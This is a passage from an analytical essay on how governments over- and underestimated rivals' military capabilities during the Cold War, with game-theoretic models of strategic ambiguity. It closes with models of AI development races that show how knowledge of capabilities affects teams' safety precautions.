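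An American bomb was imperfect insurance, because it might have deterred Hitler from using a bomb but could not have stopped him from building one. The insurance argument is also much stronger for starting the project in 1941 than for continuing it after November 1944, when the Allies knew there was no longer a danger of a German bomb.

### Soviet missile defences and the multiple warhead

In the 1960s the United States developed missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets, partly because it did not know how well the Soviet Union could shoot down its existing missiles. *MIRV* (Ruchonnet, 1976), a formerly secret history from the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, traces the development of these warheads, known as multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs.

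In 1961 the president's science advisers noted that there was no conclusive intelligence on Soviet missile defences. Planners had therefore assumed that these defences were as capable as Nike-Zeus, an interceptor the US Army had developed but the government had declined to deploy. A Pentagon study that August warned that if the Soviets could upgrade their existing anti-aircraft missiles, almost none of the planned Minuteman and Polaris missiles might get through. Whenever American laboratories later found a new way for a nuclear explosion to damage an incoming warhead, planners assumed that the Soviets had it too. Ruchonnet calls this "mirror-technology" estimation and blames it for several redesigns and long delays.

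In early 1965 another Pentagon study projected that the Soviets could have 2,000 long-range interceptors by 1971 and 8,000 short-range ones by about 1975. The analysts deliberately set this "plausible maximum" high to test whether American missiles could get through in the worst case. They had reasonably firm intelligence for only the early part of the projection. Even there, they had to assume that the Soviets were building defences against missiles, not aircraft, and that a single launch position might mean several launchers. For later years they relied on assumptions about Soviet intentions, and they compared the result with the US Army's proposed schedule for its own defences. That spring the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, decided to fund MIRV.

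The Soviets actually installed 64 interceptors around Moscow. Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Robert Norris, drawing on declassified records, report in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2004) that the first few entered service in November 1967 and the last sites in early 1970. By 1968 the Soviets required the system to stop only a single warhead or a single strike.

The larger uncertainty was about the Tallinn system, a line of launch sites across the north-west of the Soviet Union. By 1968 it had nearly 30 working complexes, usually with 18 launchers each. If its missiles could hit warheads as well as aircraft, the Soviets had about 500 more interceptors. The Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought they could, while the CIA and the Navy thought this unlikely. According to *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), NATO allies heard in March 1967 that the evidence pointed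 to an anti-aircraft system. The Secretary of Defense told the president much the same in mid-1968.

The Soviets had encouraged the worry. In 1964, according to a CIA chronology of their statements, they paraded a missile and said it could destroy any ballistic missile "at great distances". The boast gave Americans reason to think a defence existed, but because of Soviet secrecy they had to guess how large and how good it was.

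American war planners allowed for the possibility that the Moscow and Tallinn systems could shoot down incoming warheads. From January 1968, they assigned more than 100 Minuteman missiles, about a tenth of the country's land-based force, to destroying these systems. According to a reconstruction in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, each launch site would have received about eight one-megaton warheads, although a couple would have been enough if none were shot down.

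It is harder to say how far the suspected defences caused MIRV. Ruchonnet concludes that the United States would probably have adopted it either purely to get through missile defences or purely to hit a growing list of targets. McNamara also liked MIRV because it was cheaper than buying more missiles, while some Air Force officers resisted it because they wanted more missiles instead. In 1969 congressional testimony quoted in Krepon's *Why MIRV?*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter denied that MIRV was a reaction to missile defence at all. He said that warheads that simply scattered around a single target could overwhelm a defence, and that separate aiming was for hitting separate targets. But in 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told senators that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if the Soviets had no missile defence.

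Krepon thinks MIRV's advocates tried out many arguments to see which worked best, so their testimony is weak evidence of why they wanted it. The planning documents are better evidence because officials wrote them in secret, before the decision. They show that the fear of Soviet defences was real and shaped the design, but the target list was growing anyway, so that fear may not have been the only cause.

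By 1969 the United States had already built or planned enough weapons to overwhelm a far larger Soviet missile defence than its intelligence agencies expected, according to *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, a top-secret memorandum. The first MIRVed Minuteman missiles entered service in 1970. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences, and the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told Congress that this reduced the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons, as the National Security Archive recounts. The United States kept its MIRVs, which Schlesinger now called a precaution in case the Soviets broke the treaty. By 1976 the Soviets were putting multiple warheads on three new types of missile.

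### How doubt can replace weapons

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a case in which secrecy has the opposite effect. The model has two players, a big power that everyone knows is armed and a small power that begins without advanced weapons.

The small power first decides whether to fund a weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, whose inspections are inexpensive and always accurate. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack. Each side is unsure what the other is like. The small power may be "crazy", meaning it might, for example, share its weapons with terrorists. The big power may be a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. A dove gains nothing from attacking an unarmed country. A hawk attacks whether or not its opponent is armed. An opportunist would attack an unarmed country but prefers to leave an armed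 one alone.

Without inspections, the big power has to weigh the odds. Let *a* be its gain from attacking, *p* the probability that the small power is armed, *c* the extra cost of fighting an armed opponent, and *d* the harm it expects if it leaves an armed opponent in place. Attacking is worth *a* − *pc* on average and holding back is worth −*pd*, so the big power attacks if

*a* > *p*(*c* − *d*).

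If *c* − *d* is 10 and *p* is 0.4, the threshold is 4. An opportunist that would gain 3 from attacking holds back, even if the small power has no weapons. The literature calls this "deterrence by doubt". An opportunist that would gain 6 attacks, which is a damaging mistake if the small power is armed. With inspections, both opportunists would attack an unarmed country but not an armed one.

Inspections therefore give the small power a strong reason to arm. Weapons reduce the harm from an attack whether or not others can see them, but they make an attack less likely only if they are visible, because doubt protects the small power equally well whether it is armed or not. In the model, a small power that expects full disclosure always tries to arm. Under full ambiguity, the crazy type still does, but the normal type may try only sometimes if weapons are expensive enough, though it never stops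 entirely. If only crazy types were armed, doubt would protect nobody, because an opportunist would rather fight an armed crazy opponent than leave it in place.

In the model, a small power that did get weapons keeps quiet about them, because the big power would take a display as a sign that the small power was crazy, and might attack it. Baliga and Sjöström cite a North Korean official who told visiting American scientists that a report of North Korean weapons might cause the United States to act.

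Whether ambiguity helps the big power depends on how much weapons cost the small one. If weapons are very expensive, the small power would not arm even under inspection, so there is no arming for ambiguity to prevent. If they are cheap, the small power will probably arm either way, and an opportunistic big power would rather know whether it has. At costs in between, every type of big power does better under ambiguity because it faces fewer weapons. The small power may still be worse off if it suffers too many mistaken attacks.

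The model always has a second equilibrium, in which the small power discloses everything and arms, so it shows that ambiguity can restrain arming but doesn't predict that it will.

### Iraq before 2003

Baliga and Sjöström's first example is Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and seems to have kept outsiders unsure whether it had them both times. According to a study they quote by Kevin Woods and colleagues, when Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about this, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

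This fits the model's account of motive very well. It is less clear that ambiguity kept Iraq from arming. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors destroyed much of its arsenal and sanctions made rebuilding harder, so Iraq might have stayed unarmed even if it had gained nothing from doubt about its weapons.

The 2003 invasion fits the model less well. In the model, the mistake ambiguity causes is attacking a country that turns out to be armed. The United States and its allies invaded a country that turned out to be unarmed, and their main public argument was that it had weapons. The basic model doesn't include a big power that would attack an armed opponent but spare an unarmed one. Baliga and Sjöström mention this type, which they call a "tough dove", only as an extension. If the American government was a hawk, proof that he had no weapons would not have saved Saddam, but if it was a tough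 dove, he would have been safer if he could have proved it, and ambiguity was the wrong policy.

Saddam Hussein would also have had trouble proving that he had no banned weapons. In the model, inspectors are infallible and everyone believes them. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time of the invasion, but American officials argued that Iraq was hiding them. Groves had reasoned in much the same way about Germany.

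*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a problem closer to Saddam's, in which a country faces one adversary that would attack it for being weak and another that would attack it for becoming strong. Iran, which had fought an eight-year war with Iraq, is the obvious candidate for the first, and the United States for the second. Ambiguity may have helped deter Iran, but it could not also reassure the United States.

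### When doubt provokes and when it restrains

Whether ambiguity restrains a rival depends largely on what the rival can do about its doubts. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the big power already has its weapons and only chooses whether to attack, so doubt can hold it back. Roosevelt and McNamara could respond by building weapons, and doubt gave them a reason to. The same secret can discourage an attack and speed up a buildup. Companies can't attack a rival that hides its best AI model, but they can build their own, so doubt is less likely to restrain them.

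Observers are also more likely to build when building seems inexpensive compared with the harm of being unprepared. MIRVs, for example, let a country add warheads without adding missiles, and even the Manhattan Project seemed affordable compared with the harm of a Nazi victory. An observer that is ahead is especially likely to overestimate its rivals, because it tends to assume they have made the same progress.

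Ambiguity restrains rivals only under more specific conditions. The observer has to be one that exploits weakness, because doubt alarms an observer that fears strength. Weapons have to be expensive for the side keeping the secret, but not so expensive that it would never have built them. Hawks also can't be too common. In a version of the model where the big power can send a message before the small power decides whether to arm, a conciliatory message reduces arming only if hawks are fairly rare. Otherwise the small power suspects that the message comes from a hawk and arms anyway.

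Inspections don't always solve the problem, because they can expose weakness as well as strength. In the model, the small power arms when it expects inspectors because the big power cannot credibly promise to leave an unarmed country alone. If the big power could make that promise credibly, the small power would have much less reason to arm or to hide.

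## When estimates were too low, and whether they drove arming at all

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a professor at the University of Chicago, disputed the idea that governments overrate their rivals and then arm against threats that don't exist. The bomber gap, the missile gap and the fear of Soviet missile defences all suggest that they do. In his Foreign Policy article "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", Wohlstetter compared American forecasts of Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s with what the Soviets went on to build, and found that the forecasts had regularly been too low. He also found that American spending on strategic weapons had not spiralled upward. If he was right, exaggeration was not the usual error and did not drive a spiral in American spending.

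### Forecasts that fell short

The government has since declassified the intelligence agencies' estimates, so anyone can check the first claim. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history written for the CIA, Raymond Garthoff compares the forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with the later counts.

| Forecast made in | For | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
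| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

In every row, the Soviets built more than the top of the estimated range. The Air Force usually gave the highest figures, but in 1964 even its forecast for 1970 was only 600 to 900. In the last two rows, the estimates would probably have fallen further short if the superpowers had not agreed in 1972 to stop adding launchers.

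These five mistakes had a common cause. The agencies forecast well a year or two ahead, but went wrong over longer periods because they kept assuming that Soviet leaders would be content with enough missiles to deter an attack. In 1964 they agreed that the Soviets would not try to match the total American force, and they repeated this for four more years. Garthoff finds it hard to see why they thought so, since the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and had decided that this took more than 1,000 ICBMs. The CIA reviewed its record in February 1976 and admitted that the estimates of the mid and late 1960s had not conveyed how determined the Soviets were.

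The missile gap may have contributed to the later error. According to another CIA review, from 1989, the agencies cut their projections after satellites found few Soviet ICBMs. By then the Soviets had solved the technical problems with their early missiles and were ready to build in large numbers.

Analysts could also overestimate one weapon while underestimating another. In February 1960, when they were forecasting far too many ICBMs, they expected the Soviets to stop at 250 launchers for the medium-range missiles that could hit Europe. The Soviets built 709. Americans worried most about weapons that could reach the United States and assumed that Soviet planners had the same priorities, but those planners had NATO's nuclear forces close to their borders.

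### What the low forecasts prove

Between 1963 and 1967, the United States added 1,060 missile launchers and bombers to its strategic forces, while its agencies were underestimating how many ICBMs the Soviets would build. This counts against the view that inflated estimates drive arming, but it is not decisive, because missiles take years to deliver and the government had ordered some of these weapons when the forecasts were still too high.

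Wohlstetter's comparison also covered offensive missiles but not defences against them. In the late 1960s American estimates allowed for up to 7,000 Soviet anti-missile launchers, when the Soviets were installing 64. This overestimate came in the same decade as Wohlstetter's best evidence, and it affected what the United States built, since fear of such defences was one reason for putting multiple warheads on American missiles.

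George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, replied to Wohlstetter in The New York Review of Books in 1979. He wrote that the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the "worst case" in the estimates, and that officials tended to treat the worst case as the likely one. He was right about missile defences, but he conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated the Soviet ICBM buildup for several years, which was the largest Soviet programme of the period.

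Wohlstetter's point about spending has some independent support. In 1969 Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute estimated that American spending on strategic forces was $8–9 billion a year and falling, while Soviet spending was $16–18 billion and rising. The United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967, but its arsenal then grew because it put more warheads on each missile, which cost less than buying more missiles. By 1980 it had 9,200 strategic warheads and bombs to the Soviet Union's 6,000. American policy in these years therefore looks like restraint if measured in dollars or launchers, but like racing if measured in warheads.

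### Team B

The charge that the CIA underestimated the Soviets had political consequences. In 1975 members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, asked the agency to let critics study its secret data and write a competing estimate. Wohlstetter's article and the continuing growth of Soviet forces both contributed to the request. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

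Two of the three panels covered technical subjects. The third, on Soviet objectives, is the one people usually mean by "Team B". Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it, and its members already held hard-line views of the Soviet Union.

Team B concluded that the Soviets rejected the idea of mutual deterrence and were building forces to fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that within ten years the Soviets might expect to be strong enough to challenge vital Western interests directly. It saw no sign that the civilian economy was holding back Soviet strategic forces and doubted that the economy would do so soon. Someone leaked the main conclusions to the press almost immediately.

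Many of Team B's specific claims were wrong. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. It criticised the official estimate for expecting only a small force of mobile SS-16 missiles, but the Soviets deployed none. It also forecast a mobile missile defence that never appeared. It found no evidence that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without sound, and treated the lack of evidence as ominous.

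Team B was also wrong about Soviet military spending. The official view from 1976 was that it was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. In 1982 CIA analysts worked out that it had grown by about 2 percent a year since 1976, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown at all. Spending growth had slowed at about the time Team B was describing a relentless buildup.

Garthoff, who reports these comparisons, was not a neutral source, since he had argued against Pipes's reading of Soviet intentions during the 1970s. But readers can check Team B's numbers without relying on his other claims, and nearly all the errors he lists make the Soviet Union look more dangerous than it was.

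Pipes never accepted that Team B had failed. In 2003 he said the team had been asked whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from American strategy, and the answer had turned out to be yes. The political scientist Richard Betts thinks the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Soviet military doctrine for fighting a war was plainly offensive, as Pipes said, but there was much evidence that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid nuclear war at almost any cost. Team B failed to separate the question of how the Soviets would fight a war from whether they wanted one.

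Interviews with former Soviet officials after the Cold War support Betts's distinction. Nearly all of them said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. But the officials had reason to make their old plans sound defensive, so Soviet technical records are better evidence.

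### The window of vulnerability

The most consequential overestimate of the 1970s was about accuracy. The United States kept 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, and only a warhead that landed close by could destroy one. Engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads fall. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance *r*, its chance of success is roughly

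1 − 0.5^((*r*/CEP)²).

Suppose *r* is 300 metres. With a CEP of 400 metres, one warhead has about a 32 percent chance of destroying the silo, and two have about a 54 percent chance. With a CEP of 250 metres, two warheads have about an 86 percent chance. An analyst who underestimates the CEP by 150 metres can therefore make a poor gamble look like a workable plan of attack.

In October 1977 the Soviets began testing improved versions of their three main multiple-warhead missiles. American intelligence put their accuracy at 220 to 280 metres. By 1981 the agencies estimated that a well-executed Soviet strike, with two warheads for each silo, could destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force, rising to about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. New American missiles would not be ready until the middle or end of the decade, and people called the years in between the "window of vulnerability". Bunn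 and Tsipis, who trace the idea to the 1977 tests, write that it dominated American strategic thinking for some years.

Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked these estimates against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee. The papers include results from Soviet flight tests, which showed a CEP of about 400 metres for one of the improved missiles and similar results for the other two. The Soviets did not decide to develop the missiles that achieved 220 metres until 1983, and they deployed the first in 1988. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

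The Americans also thought Soviet silos were much stronger than they were. They estimated that the silos could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, and in some cases 15,000 to 25,000. According to Kataev's papers, the strongest were built for 1,500, and about 40 percent of the silos in 1979 could withstand no more than 150. This mattered because American analysts compared what each side would have left after being attacked. In 1978 they expected about 650 Soviet ICBMs to survive an American first strike. Podvig puts the figure for 1979 at about 300.

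It is unclear how much Team B had to do with this. Podvig notes that after 1976 the official estimates put the accuracy of the older Soviet missiles at about 400 metres instead of 470, as Team B's side had urged. Garthoff thinks the important change came from the 1977 tests, which seemed to go better than expected. The agencies had overestimated the older missiles' accuracy even before Team B, since Soviet records put their CEP at 650 to 700 metres.

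Even if the accuracy estimates had been right, the Soviets could not have used the window safely. They had no way to destroy American missile submarines at sea, and surviving bombers could also have retaliated. Advocates of the window argued that only land-based missiles were accurate enough to hit Soviet silos, so after losing them a president could retaliate only against cities, knowing that the Soviets would then strike American cities. On this view the Soviets would not need to attack, because the threat would be enough to win concessions elsewhere.

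Critics of SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting strategic weapons, relied heavily on this argument, and the United States never ratified it. According to Podvig, the argument also opened the way for the ten-warhead MX missile, the submarine-launched Trident II and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. The Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers* points out that MX and Trident II put Soviet silos in the same danger that Americans had feared for their own.

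In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft found that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It still recommended building the MX, a new land-based missile, and putting it in the existing Minuteman silos. The case for the missile had been that those silos were vulnerable, so by 1983 its supporters evidently had other reasons for wanting it.

### Did the superpowers react to each other?

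The fate of the MX fits the broader objection that states arm because of their doctrines, budgets and domestic politics, and would do much the same whatever they believed about their rivals. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) make a version of this case in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*. They wrote it for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, in defence of American nuclear modernisation, and relied partly on interviews with former officials. They reject the claims that American programmes set off Soviet ones and that the Soviets would have matched American restraint, though they don't deny that the superpowers influenced each other.

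Many of the officials they interviewed quoted Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." A 1995 study for the Pentagon provides better evidence. It concluded that the number of weapons the Soviets built depended mainly on the needs of their defence industry, which had to keep its factories busy. Podvig, who has no sympathy for the American buildup, agrees that Soviet arming continued largely through inertia. In the early 1970s, Soviet leaders approved three new multiple-warhead ICBMs at once, largely to satisfy the design bureaus that made them and to save money on converting silos.

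The United States had its own internal reasons to arm. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), James Schlesinger argued before he became Secretary of Defense that an "underlying Pearl Harbor complex" had led Americans to build bombers and ICBMs quickly. A country that had once suffered a disastrous surprise attack would prepare for another even if its rival's forces were small.

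This evidence rules out a simple picture in which each side matches the other's last move, but exaggerated estimates can still cause harm if only one side reacts to them. Trachtenberg and colleagues themselves describe American programmes as an effort to preserve deterrence against a massive Soviet buildup. If so, it mattered whether Americans had judged that buildup correctly. Soviet inertia made the buildup easier to misjudge. The Soviet programme had not slackened after reaching rough equality, and in 1977 American intelligence took this as a sign of ambition, although a programme running on inertia would not have slackened either.

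The 1995 study found that the Soviets did respond to improvements in American technology, though not to American numbers. Kistiakowsky surmised that the Soviet ICBM buildup followed from their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Brown's remark is also a weak test, because the American "cuts" of the 1970s included a large increase in warheads, so Soviet planners had little reason to see them as restraint.

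A harder objection is that officials may use an alarming estimate to win support for a programme they already want. When the CIA lowered its figures for Soviet spending, Reagan's officials stopped quoting them and continued their buildup. Such estimates can still affect what gets built, because officials need money from Congress, which may not provide it unless it sees a threat. But correcting the estimate will achieve less than hoped, since officials can look for another argument.

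The Pentagon's history of the competition, finished in 1981, found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected sweeping generalisations about either action and reaction or a fixed Soviet design. That seems right. A false estimate could still change the speed or design of a buildup, but one should be wary of any account in which it explains the whole buildup.

### Which cases people remember

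The missile gap is the best-known Cold War estimate. Far fewer people know about the 709 medium-range missiles, and hardly anyone remembers the forecasts that were right. Cases became famous because they combined a large error, a public row and a lot of spending. Anyone who studies only the famous cases will find that exaggeration and arming go together, because those cases were selected for having both.

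The forgotten cases include overestimates that did little harm and forecasts that were accurate. In the mid-1950s the agencies greatly overestimated the growth of the Soviet submarine fleet and expected aircraft carriers that the Soviets did not build. Garthoff says neither error had an important influence on policy. Throughout the 1970s the agencies correctly projected the number of Soviet missile launchers and bombers under treaty limits. A study of whether exaggeration causes arming has to include alarms that did not lead to arming and buildups that happened without an alarm.

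If a government acts on a warning and its rival then holds back, the warning looks false afterwards, even if it was right. The Soviets never built thousands of anti-missile launchers, but in 1972 they signed a treaty that prohibited it, and nobody can be sure what they would have done without the treaty.

Scoring forecasts for accuracy is difficult. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Abbot Smith wrote that whenever he gave a talk about the estimates, someone asked for their score, and his answer was usually "vague and unconvincing". A simple count of right and wrong judgments would give a trivial judgment as much weight as a forecast of war.

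The CIA's 1989 review used a more practical method, comparing forecast and actual dates for all 17 strategic weapon systems that the agencies had expected the Soviets to bring into service since 1970. Ten arrived later than forecast, six on time and one early. The review also found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 exaggerated how fast the Soviets would modernise their forces. In 1975, for example, the agencies expected the Soviets to replace more than 90 percent of their missiles and bombers within ten years, but they replaced less than 60 percent. So Wohlstetter was right that estimates were too low in the 1960s, but his article appeared just as the agencies were starting to overestimate.

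The review covered every system, so it could find errors in both directions. But it measured only accuracy, and a fair test of whether exaggeration drives arming would need more. Researchers would have to choose the forecasts by a rule fixed in advance, such as every major weapon over a given period, and check them against the rival's own records. They would have to count an assumption that analysts repeated for five years as a single mistake. For each forecast, they would need to know who believed it, what those people did, and what they had planned to do before they saw it.

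That last item is the hardest to find, even for the Cold War, and nearly all of the evidence so far is American. Garthoff notes that historians still know little about how Soviet intelligence estimated Western forces, though the evidence they have suggests that it also exaggerated them considerably.

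## What knowing a rival's capability does to safety in a race

Historical records seldom show what a government would have done if it had judged its rival correctly. In a mathematical model, one can change only what the contenders know and work out how their behaviour changes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) does this for AI and concludes that the race becomes more dangerous the more the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. If that is right, correcting a false estimate could do harm. In a later model, whether such knowledge increases the danger depends on the kind of race.

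### Three levels of knowledge

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

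A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, which seldom lets a weak team catch a strong one if μ is 10, but if μ is 0.1, the most reckless team nearly always wins.

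Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. They begin with teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

With no information, every team chooses the same safety and wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

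*s* = μ/(*en*).

If this or either of the formulas below gives more than 1, the team chooses 1.

With private information, each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others'. The same balancing of gain and cost gives

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).

Weak teams now take the biggest risks. A weak team seldom wins, so it gives up little by making its rare victories more dangerous.

With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability, and what matters is the leader's lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only with a safety below *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* − Δ is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, that is, if *s* is more than Δ/*e*. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to overtake, so

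*s* = Δ/*e*.

### Why knowing more can be worse

In a race between two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1.5, both choose a safety of 0.75 if they have no information, and the risk of disaster is 25 percent. With private information, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety of *x*/2. The larger of two random capabilities between 0 and 1.5 averages 1, so the winner's safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent. With public information, the winner's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The lead averages 0.5, but the cap lowers average safety slightly, so the risk is about 52 percent.

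A strong team that knows its strength is no more careful than an ignorant one, because the other teams have changed their behaviour too. When all the teams are ignorant and choose the same safety level, their scores span the same range as their capabilities, 1.5. With private information, stronger teams use half their advantage to be safer, which narrows the range of scores to 0.75. A team that cuts its safety slightly can then overtake twice as many possible rivals. Even a team with the highest possible capability, which is certain to win, chooses a safety level of only 0.75, and every weaker team chooses less.

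Public information makes the outcomes more extreme. When information is public, the lead is below 0.25 in about 31 percent of races, so the leader's safety is also below 0.25. With private information, the winner's safety is that low in only 11 percent of races. But in 11 percent of races with public information, the leader is so far ahead that it takes every precaution, which never happens with private information.

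In this example, almost all the extra danger comes from teams learning their own capability. Learning the rival's adds only two percentage points. A developer in 2026 already has its own test results, so its choice is between private and public information. The following risks, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, show that which is safer depends on the parameter values.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No information | Private | Public |
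|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Halving enmity makes public information slightly safer than private, while doubling μ makes it twice as dangerous as private. With private information, a race between two teams is dangerous only if both are weak, which quickly becomes unlikely as μ grows. With public information, it is dangerous if the teams are close in capability, which becomes unlikely more slowly.

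Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when information is private and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 10 and full enmity, the risk is about 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues tentatively suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can hinder trust. In the abstract of the 2016 journal version of their paper, they make the lessons conditional on the results persisting in more realistic models. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) similarly worried that openness about source code and science, and possibly about capability, could make the race so close that no team could win while using a safety method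 that causes delay.

Lower enmity reduces the risk at every level of knowledge. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study one way to lower it, in which firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose two firms with full enmity each pledge half, and regard money going to good causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. By their formula, effective enmity falls from 1 to about 0.63, and a leader with a lead of 0.6 can raise its safety from 0.6 to 0.96 without hiding anything from its rival.

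### Who exaggerates

Armstrong and colleagues assume that any information the teams have is true. The examples below, which are not in the paper, extend its public-information case to false beliefs. In these examples, enmity is 1, and the leader has a capability of 1.2 and the laggard 0.6, so the true lead is 0.6. The laggard sees how much safety the leader has chosen and drops out if it thinks it could win only by taking no precautions.

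| What the teams believe | Leader's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the truth | 0.6 | Leader | 40% |
| Laggard overstates itself by 0.4, and the leader believes it | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| Leader overstates itself by 0.3, and knows the laggard believes it | 0.9 | Leader | 10% |
| Leader underestimates the laggard by 0.3 | 0.9 | Laggard | just over 70% |

When the laggard exaggerates, the leader thinks its lead is only 0.2 and gives up two-thirds of its precautions to protect that lead, which doubles the risk. If the leader exaggerates instead, the laggard thinks it is 0.9 behind and the leader can be more careful, which cuts the risk by three-quarters.

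The leader's bluff works only if the laggard drops out. At full enmity the laggard gets nothing whenever it loses, so it would be no worse off racing on without any precautions. Its score would then be 0.6 against the leader's 0.3, and it would win with an AI that is certain to cause a disaster. A laggard can also overtake a leader that overrates itself by mistake, if the laggard knows that the leader's estimate is too high.

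In the last row, the leader underestimates the laggard's capability, relaxes, and loses to the laggard, which has to cut its safety to just under 0.3 to overtake. A smaller mistake is even more dangerous here. If the leader underestimates the laggard by only 0.1, it chooses a safety of 0.7, and the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1.

A laggard in this model has no reason to exaggerate. At full enmity it gets nothing either way, and at lower enmity boasting hurts it, since it also suffers if the leader's AI fails. It would do better to hide its strength and overtake a leader that had relaxed. So if real laggards exaggerate, they must want something outside the race, such as investment. Khrushchev, who was behind in missiles, wanted Americans to believe in Soviet power.

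In *Showing Off or Laying Low?*, Denter, Morgan and Sisak (2018) reached a compatible result for contests in general. A newcomer of unknown talent competes with an incumbent of known talent, and the newcomer can pay to reveal its talent beforehand. A newcomer about as talented as the incumbent does better to stay quiet, because revealing its talent would make the incumbent try harder. Only an exceptionally talented newcomer shows off, and the incumbent then makes less effort. The paper's example is a mystery entrant in a high-school swimming race. Mark Spitz, an Olympic champion long past his prime, should keep his name secret, while Michael Phelps should leak it. Showing off is a costly signal that costs the talented less, so a weak newcomer cannot profitably imitate a strong one, whereas a press release about an AI model costs much the same whether or not the model is any good.

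### When the better team can lose

The small underestimate is so dangerous because in Armstrong and colleagues' model the higher score always wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They have two states, whose scores can be written *k*₁ and *k*₂, and the first wins with probability

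1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

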